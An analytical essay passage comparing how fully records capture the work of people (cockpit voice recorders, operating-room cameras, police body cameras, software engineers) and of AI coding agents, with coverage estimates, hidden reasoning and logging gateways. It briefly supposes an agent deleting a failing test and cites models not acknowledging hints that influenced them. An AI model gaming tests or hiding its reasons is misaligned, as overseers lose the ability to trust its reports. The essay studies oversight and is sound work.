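The record of the trades is less likely to be lost. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks orders in American stocks and options. In November, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of it while collecting substantially the same information. An investigator could then see exactly when a trader placed an order but find no record of the conversation that led to it, much as someone reviewing an AI agent's work might see its tool calls but not its reasoning.

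### Cockpit recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder stores its speed, altitude, control positions and dozens of other measurements for at least the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound, but until recently American rules required it to keep only the last two hours.

The voice recorder's main microphone is usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots. It picks up their conversation, alarms and the clicks of switches, and investigators can even work out engine speed from the noise. The recorder also stores radio traffic. Once its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. If the recorder holds $T$ hours and runs for another $r$ hours after an event, the sound of that event survives only if

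$$r < T.$$

After a crash, the power usually fails and the recorder stops, so $r$ is close to zero. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and may take off again before anyone asks for the recording.

In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. By the time Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, therefore had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions. One important remark, the crew's radio call to the tower about lights on the runway, survived because air traffic control keeps its own recordings.

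The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which cockpit voice recorders had overwritten the sound. By January 2024, overwriting had hampered at least 14 more of its investigations, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The rule extends the minimum recording time to 25 hours on new aircraft, which for airliners means those built since May 16, 2025. A separate law gives airlines until May 2030 to refit older ones. The EU has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

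Storage can't have been the main obstacle. At the rate used earlier for intelligible speech, 25 hours of audio from one microphone takes up only 180 MB. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder for a new aircraft costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing working recorders costs more, about $25,000 each, or $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in the current American fleet that have one.

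Pilots objected mostly to the loss of privacy, which came up in 37 of the 114 comments the FAA received. Some pilots and unions feared that airlines would use the recordings for discipline, or that investigators would hear conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. Others expected crews to censor themselves, which could cause accidents because pilots need to speak up when something seems wrong.

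The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licenses. Federal law also prevents the NTSB from releasing the audio to the public, though it can publish relevant parts of a transcript. But once the FAA returns a recorder to the airline, it has no control over what the airline does with the contents. The unions' worry about employers is therefore reasonable, even if the FAA follows its rules.

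Pilots' unions have resisted cameras even more firmly. The NTSB has recommended cockpit video since 2000, but the FAA hasn't required it on airliners. The unions argue that footage could leak or be misused, and that better data recorders would do more for safety.

The Air India crash of June 2025 is a strong argument for cockpit cameras. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position seconds after takeoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The report paraphrases this exchange and gives the time each switch moved, but doesn't identify who moved them. A camera would probably have shown who did, though not why.

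### Cameras in operating rooms

Some hospitals record surgery with systems modeled on flight recorders. The best-known, the OR Black Box, combines video and sound from the operating room with the patient's vital signs and data from the surgical equipment. Hospitals generally install it by choice. *The OR black box in urology* describes systematic monitoring of operations as still largely absent from routine practice.

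Operations already produce written records, which researchers can check against the video. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. The hospital's safety checklist has 28 items, which the team is supposed to discuss aloud at three points while a nurse ticks them off on a computer. According to the written records, the teams completed 89% of the items, but the researchers heard someone address only 47% at the right time.

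| Checklist item | Completed according to the video | Completed according to the written record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, just before the incision | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 31 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Check of the anesthesia machine | 1 of 45 | 31 of 45 |

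The gap is partly due to strict scoring. The video showed staff checking the anesthesia machine without saying so, and those checks counted as missed. Every team counted its instruments and sponges aloud, but often too early for the count to qualify. So for some of the items the nurse ticked, the staff had done the work but hadn't discussed it at the right moment. The missing introductions are harder to excuse, since introductions have to be spoken.

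*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 blood vessel procedures that also found a gap between reported and observed use of the checklist. The paper points out that the person who reports whether the team followed the checklist is usually on the team and may feel pressure to report success. An AI agent's harness avoids this particular problem because it logs each tool call whether or not the agent would have reported it.

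Written records also leave out mistakes. In 132 keyhole operations at one hospital, analysts using the recorder found a median of 20 errors per operation, according to the American College of Surgeons. Most were presumably minor, such as misjudging the distance to a piece of tissue. *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays* explains that staff often don't document errors and near misses, mostly because they correct them before the patient comes to harm.

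Video doesn't fully replace the surgeon's notes, though, because a surgeon can write down something that the camera didn't capture. Video was more complete in 15 thyroid operations, scoring 83.9 for completeness compared with 47.5 for the notes, according to *Video Documentation in Thyroidectomy and an Evaluation of Operative Notes*. But in *Imaging for Quality Control*, a study of bowel cancer surgery, information on how the surgeons had controlled the blood vessels was adequate in only 40% of the recorded steps, compared with 73% in the notes from earlier operations.

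Recording also depends on the staff's cooperation. The Copenhagen hospital turned the system off whenever it didn't have consent. At another hospital, staff turned the cameras around or unplugged them, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*. The staff came to trust the system more after managers explained how it removed identities and deleted the data.

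Stanford Medicine (2022) describes similar safeguards at its hospital, where the system blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes recordings after 30 days. These rules are sensible when the aim is to improve teamwork, but they make the recordings much less useful for accountability. If a patient complained six weeks after an operation, the video would already have been deleted, and even a retained copy might not show who had made a mistake.

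People who agree to wear microphones may also talk differently. Surgeons had less irrelevant conversation when they were recorded during laparoscopic operations, which may be good for patients (*Audio-video recording during laparoscopic surgery reduces irrelevant conversation between surgeons*).

### Police body cameras

A police officer's work can take place anywhere in a city, so the camera has to travel with the officer. In most departments, the officer also has to start it.

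In New York, auditors looked for footage of a sample of emergency calls to which the police had sent officers. They found 7,797 videos, but for another 4,319 dispatches, or 36%, the police department couldn't find any. Officers had started late or stopped early in 1,436 of the videos, according to NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage*. If each video corresponds to one dispatch, the share with apparently complete footage is

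$$\frac{7{,}797 - 1{,}436}{7{,}797 + 4{,}319} = \frac{6{,}361}{12{,}116} \approx 53\%.$$

Missing footage could mean that an officer didn't activate the camera, or that the department lost or mislabeled the file. A summary of the audit by the NYC Comptroller (2025) suggests that some footage is missing because officers didn't activate their cameras, since officers in some boroughs activated them less often than officers in others.

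Atlanta's police did better, recording 88% of encounters in 2024, up from 33% in an audit covering late 2016 to mid-2018. About 20% started late or ended early, according to *Audit: Bodycam Use Improving among Atlanta Police Officers* (2025). If that is a share of the recordings, the department had complete footage of roughly 70% of encounters. Firearms or emergency equipment now trigger some of its cameras automatically, so officers don't decide whether to record the moments that probably matter most.

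These percentages are shares of encounters, so they don't measure how many minutes or details of each encounter were recorded. A camera on an officer's chest can run for the whole encounter and still miss what the officer saw to one side, or what happened when a suspect stood too close to the lens.

Footage that exists may also be hard to get. Between 2020 and 2024, people appealed 355 times after New York's police refused or failed to release footage, and the department granted 344 (97%) of the appeals, which suggests that it should have released most of that footage the first time. Since March 2026, the department's policy has been to release footage of critical incidents, such as those involving serious injury or death, within 30 days, according to *New NYPD Body Camera Policy Establishes 30-Day Deadline to Release Footage* (2026).

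### Thinking aloud on duty

Recording works best when work is done through a single channel that the worker can't easily leave or switch off, such as a call center's phone line. It works less well for traders, who can use another phone, and for police officers, who often control their own cameras.

No recorder captures workers' thoughts, but some professions require people to say more of them aloud. Airline pilots call out speeds and altitudes and announce changes to the controls. Below 10,000 feet, American rules also forbid conversation unrelated to the flight, so a recording of an approach should consist mostly of talk about flying. The surgical checklist has a similar purpose, which is why the Copenhagen study gave no credit for silent checks.

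These habits exist so that colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, but they also leave a record somewhat like an AI agent's chain of thought. The record includes only what the procedure requires people to say and what they choose to add. If neither Air Canada pilot had mentioned the lights, even a 25-hour recorder would have captured no sign that the pilots had noticed them.

The recording also ends when the shift does. American rules limit airline pilots to 1,000 hours of flying in any 365 days. With the 17-hour waking day used earlier, a pilot who reached that limit would spend

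$$\frac{1{,}000}{17 \times 365} \approx 16\%$$

of their waking time in flight. A recorder wouldn't pick up a pilot telling a colleague at the hotel that they had barely slept, though that might explain a bad approach better than anything either of them said in the cockpit.

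## Estimating the size of the difference

Recording practices vary so much that neither people nor AI agents have a typical level of coverage. Comparing them with numbers is easier within a single job that both do. Software engineering is a good choice because researchers have measured how engineers spend their days and how coding agents spend their runs.

Coverage is the share of the work that a record contains. Divide the work into five channels: reading, thinking, talking, typing and acting. If channel $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the work, and the record contains a fraction $r_i$ of that channel, then

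$$C = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose a clerk spends 60% of her time talking and 40% typing, and the shop records all of the typing and none of the talk. Then $C = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1$, or 40% of her time.

### How the unit changes the answer

The same record can cover very different shares of the work, depending on whether the work is measured in time, words, actions or decisions. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran agents in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and timed their steps. The models spent at most 9% of their running time processing new input, because the servers saved earlier computations. But the agents read, on average, between 1.5 and 7.3 new tokens for every token they wrote, so reading made up 60–88% of the new tokens. If the context is counted each time it was repeated, reading made up more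 than 98% of all tokens. A log of everything these models wrote and nothing they read would therefore cover at least 91% of their running time, but less than 2% of their tokens with repeats included.

Token counts are also a poor guide to how much work a task involved. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software problems and found that one run could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another on the same problem. Of the problems that experts thought would take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

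Counting actions has a different flaw, which is that it treats all actions as equally important. In one setup that Yuan and colleagues tested, a model tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95.4% of the attempts failed. If a log included all of those attempts but missed one command that deleted a customer database, it would still cover 2,757 of 2,758 actions, or 99.96%.

Consequential decisions are probably closest to what an investigator cares about, but someone has to judge which decisions were consequential. The estimate below therefore uses time first and decisions second.

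### An engineer's day

Suppose the lamp shop's software sometimes pays a refund twice, and the shop can give the problem to an engineer or a coding agent. The largest source on how engineers spend their time is *Today was a Good Day*, a survey by Meyer, Barr and colleagues with 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists the survey's figures for a typical day, which are grouped here into five rows.

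| Activity | Share of the day |
|---|---|
| Coding, fixing bugs, testing and reviewing code | 44% |
| Meetings, helping colleagues, interruptions and networking | 26% |
| Email | 10% |
| Specifications, documentation, learning and administration | 9% |
| Breaks and miscellaneous | 11% |

Without the last row, talking takes up $26/89$, or 29%, of the working time, and computer work takes up the other 71%. Some of the help and interruptions presumably came by chat, so 29% may be a little high.

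Other studies give broadly similar figures. The same calculation gives about 21% for the pandemic study's own sample of 192 engineers, all working from home. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that developers spent about two hours a day in scheduled and unscheduled meetings. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated that meetings alone took 17.5% of their week. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports only about 12% for communication and meetings among 484 Microsoft developers, but its published shares seem to be medians and don't add up to 100%, so they can't serve as weights.

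The computer time still has to be divided between channels. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies. Over 220 workdays, the software counted 3,515,793 keystrokes and 798,266 mouse clicks, or about 16,000 keystrokes and 3,600 clicks a day. At an assumed five keystrokes or one click a second, typing takes 53 minutes, or 11% of the average 8.4-hour day. Clicking takes an hour, or 12%, which is the share for acting if every click counts as an action.

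The remaining 48% is reading and thinking at the computer. People do both at once, so the estimate simply gives each of them half.

Typing would be about 30% of the words the engineer produces that day, although it takes only 11% of the time. Sixteen thousand keystrokes are at most 2,700 words, and the earlier estimate for speech was 6,000 words in a shift.

### The agent's run

For the agent, the figures from Yuan and colleagues for Gemma 4, a small Google model, on a set of software engineering tasks will do as an example. Running the tools took up to 17.7% of the time on these tasks. Of the model's own time, 9% went to processing new input and 91% to writing tokens. About 46% of those tokens were reasoning, 48% were tool calls and 6% were messages. Thinking therefore took

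$$0.823 \times 0.91 \times 0.46 \approx 34\%$$

of the run. Writing a tool call, such as the text of a code change, counts as typing here, and waiting for the tool to finish counts as acting. A stronger model could have quite different shares.

### Coverage by time

We assume that the shop stores its engineer's emails, chats, code changes and system logs, but doesn't record screens. The agent runs in a harness that the shop controls. In the table, "m" marks a measured value, "a" an assumed one, and "m/a" a measured count combined with an assumption.

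| Channel | Engineer: share of time | Engineer: fraction recorded | Agent: share of time | Agent: fraction recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% (a) | 0.1–0.5 (a) | 7% (m) | 0.9–1 (m/a) |
| Thinking | 24% (a) | 0–0.05 (a) | 34% (m) | 0–1 (a) |
| Talking | 29% (m) | 0–0.2 (a) | 5% (m) | 0.9–1 (m/a) |
| Typing | 11% (m/a) | 0.5–0.95 (a) | 36% (m) | 0.9–1 (m/a) |
| Acting | 12% (m/a) | 0.5–0.95 (a) | 18% (m) | 0.9–1 (m/a) |

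The engineer's fractions are all guesses, but there are reasons to keep some of them low. Developers in the study by Meyer and colleagues used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of the 8.4 hours. For the rest, the researchers could tell a meeting from a coffee break only if the developer had reported it. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) drew on extensive logs from a large technology company, but they lacked information about what the engineers were acting on. In the coordination study, everyone except managers spent more time in unplanned conversations than in scheduled meetings, the kind that note-taking software usually joins.

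The agent's 0.9 comes from the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI's transcripts held a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. The fraction of the agent's thinking that is recorded depends on the provider. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested don't show users their reasoning. Using 0 for hidden reasoning is too strict when there is a summary, and using 1 for visible reasoning is generous because it assumes the model wrote down all its thinking.

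For the engineer, the low and high estimates are

$$0.24(0.1) + 0.24(0) + 0.29(0) + 0.11(0.5) + 0.12(0.5) \approx 14\%,$$

$$0.24(0.5) + 0.24(0.05) + 0.29(0.2) + 0.11(0.95) + 0.12(0.95) \approx 41\%.$$

For the agent, they are

$$0.34(0) + 0.66(0.9) \approx 59\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.34(1) + 0.66(1) = 100\%.$$

On these assumptions, the agent's record is more complete than the engineer's by between 18 and 86 percentage points. This range assumes that the 48% is split evenly between reading and thinking. If it were all reading, the engineer's high estimate would rise to 52%, and if it were all thinking, it would fall to 30%.

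### What could be recorded and what remains a year later

The figures so far are for what the shop records. The table below repeats the calculation, with the same weights, for what the shop could record and for the records it still has after a year. All the fractions are assumptions.

| Channel | Recordable: engineer | Recordable: agent | Retained: engineer | Retained: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
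| Reading | 0.9–1 | 1 | 0–0.4 | 0–1 |
| Thinking | 0–0.5 | 0–1 | 0–0.05 | 0–1 |
| Talking | 0.5–1 | 1 | 0–0.15 | 0–1 |
| Typing | 1 | 1 | 0.4–0.95 | 0.4–1 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–1 |
| **Coverage** | **59–88%** | **66–100%** | **6–36%** | **16–100%** |

Reaching the engineer's 88% would require a screen recorder, an always-on microphone, and an engineer who thinks aloud half the time. Researchers have come close to this for short periods. The SAP study recorded developers' screens, keyboards, mouse movements and wristband signals while they worked on set tasks. But the researchers had to label about 66 hours of screen recordings by hand, and on the three ordinary workdays in between, the developers kept their own notes of what they did.

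The ranges for recordable work overlap between agents and engineers. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the shop could in principle get a more complete record of an engineer who thinks aloud than of its own agent, though few engineers would agree to be recorded while doing so.

The retained ranges overlap by about as much. The agent's 16% is for a shop that relied on its provider's 30-day logs and kept no transcripts. After a year, it has only the code the agent wrote and a few system logs, which it would also have for the engineer. The agent still scores higher, but only because it spent more of its time writing code. Records of an engineer's offline work can also last. *Sketches and Diagrams in Practice* (2017) found that software practitioners usually drew on paper or whiteboards but archived most of their sketches.

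### Coverage by decisions

Most of what an engineer does in a day matters little to an investigation. The decision that matters might be to stop the software from checking whether a refund has already gone out. To reconstruct that decision, an investigator would want to know what information the engineer had, why they chose this solution, what colleagues said, what code they wrote and what they ran. Each of these five items has a weight of 0.2, and $r_i$ is the share of decisions for which the record contains item $i$.

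*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) provides some evidence of how often engineers' reasons are recorded. It searched the documents around 63 Git commits (saved code changes) for explanations. The need for the change appeared for 34 commits (54%). Details such as the alternatives, validation or side effects each appeared for at most nine (14%). The estimate uses 54% and 14% as the high and low values for the share of the engineer's thinking that is recorded.

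For written code and actions, 0.9 to 1 seems reasonable, because abandoned drafts matter less here than the final change. Leaving the engineer's reading and talking as before gives

$$0.2(0.1 + 0.14 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.9) \approx 41\%,$$

$$0.2(0.5 + 0.54 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) \approx 65\%.$$

An agent also writes commit messages, so its low value for thinking should be no worse than the engineer's. Its coverage is then

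$$0.2(0.9 + 0.14 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) \approx 75\%$$

at the low end and 100% at the high end. The difference shrinks to between 10 and 59 points, mostly because the engineer's code and actions now count for 40% of the total instead of 23%.

This calculation counts any stated reason, true or not. In Young's experiments, models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them in roughly 40% to 90% of cases. If the same rates applied here, the agent's 100% would fall to between 88% and 98%. The engineer's figure would fall too, but nobody has tested commit messages in this way.

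### What the result depends on

If the shop only wants to know what changed in its software, the difference almost disappears, because the engineer and the agent save their code in the same place and Git records both in the same way. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for more informative commit messages, points out that a commit by either a person or an AI agent keeps the final change but loses the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

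The difference grows if the shop also asks how the code reached its final state. In *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues call research based on version control histories "incomplete and imprecise", partly because the histories can't link code changes to other activities such as test runs. An agent's transcript would show each test next to the edit that prompted it. If the agent ran a test, saw that it failed and deleted it, the transcript would contain all three steps.

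Hidden reasoning affects the agent's figure most and can lower it by up to 34 points when measured by time. Recording screens and conversations would raise the engineer's figure most. If the shop recorded every conversation, the engineer's high estimate would rise by 23 points, to 64%.

Some comparisons reverse the result. Take a call-center worker who spends 70% of the shift on calls, 10% reading, 10% thinking, 5% typing and 5% acting. Suppose the company records 90% of the calls and 80% of what is on the screen, along with everything the worker types and does in its software. Then

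$$0.7(0.9) + 0.1(0.8) + 0.1(0) + 0.05(1) + 0.05(1) = 81\%.$$

By contrast, an agent on a private computer whose owner has turned off the transcript leaves traces only with the websites it contacted. If those sites recorded 30% of its actions and nothing else, its coverage would be $0.18 \times 0.3$, or about 5%. These inputs are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on them.

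### When people and agents work together

In practice, the engineer and the agent would probably share the job. If each made half of the decisions, coverage would be the average of their figures, or 58% to 82%. But an average can hide gaps in the most important information. Suppose the head of support tells the engineer in the corridor to stop checking for duplicate refunds because the check is slow, and the engineer types "remove the duplicate check" to the agent. The agent's transcript could be complete and still not show who wanted the check removed or why.

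For a decision made in two steps, an investigator needs both. If the company records 95% of what agents do but only 10% of spoken instructions, and the two are independent, the share of decisions with a complete record is

$$0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%.$$

Speaking to the agent directly would help, because the agent's software has to convert the speech into input the model can process, and the operator could then store the instruction.

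An agent can also hand work over to a person. Kolt asks whether AI agents should be allowed to appoint human "subagents", for example by paying people online to do tasks the agents can't do themselves. He also asks whether a human subagent should report only to the agent or also to the human the agent works for. If subagents report only to the agent, the only record of their work may be what they type back, as with the warehouse worker who inspected the returned lamp.

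AI can also create records of human work that previously went unrecorded. The SAP paper describes earlier interviews in which developers said they used AI to get quick answers without disturbing colleagues, though they still considered their colleagues' answers more reliable. If a third of the engineer's talking moved to a chatbot on a company account, the engineer's coverage by time would rise by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

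### Two opposite conclusions

Someone could argue that digital logging has nearly closed the gap. This works best for an engineer at home whose employer records the screen and 90% of conversations. With the same weights and 0.05 for thinking, coverage is

$$0.24(1) + 0.24(0.05) + 0.29(0.9) + 0.11(1) + 0.12(1) \approx 74\%.$$

That is higher than the 59% for an agent whose provider hides its reasoning. But the comparison depends on the work happening on a screen, the employer recording what is on it, and a picture of a page being as good as the exact text an agent received. Surveys find that workplace monitoring is common, but much of it doesn't store what is on workers' screens. The comparison also depends on reasons not mattering much, since unrecorded thinking accounts for 23 of the missing 26 points. The argument therefore holds for some desk jobs with unusually strict monitoring, but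 not for office work in general.

The opposite argument is that the difference is one of kind, because only an AI agent has a single point through which everything passes. Nobody could create such a point between an engineer and the rest of the world, but Yuan and colleagues built one for the agents in their experiments. They put a gateway between Claude Code and the model that forwarded and logged every request, and they gave each agent its own key to tell the agents' requests apart.

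A gateway can also help the operator find out how much is missing. It can count the requests, and each new context normally repeats the earlier steps, so a lost entry often leaves a visible gap. For the engineer, even the total is an estimate, because the 29% for talking comes from developers' own reports of how they spent their time, and there is no record of the conversations they forgot.

This argument holds only if the agent stays inside the harness and one party has access to everything, including the reasoning. The agent's operator often lacks access to the reasoning, as the 34-point loss shows. Meeting both conditions makes it possible to record the agent's work, but doesn't ensure that anyone records it or keeps the records.
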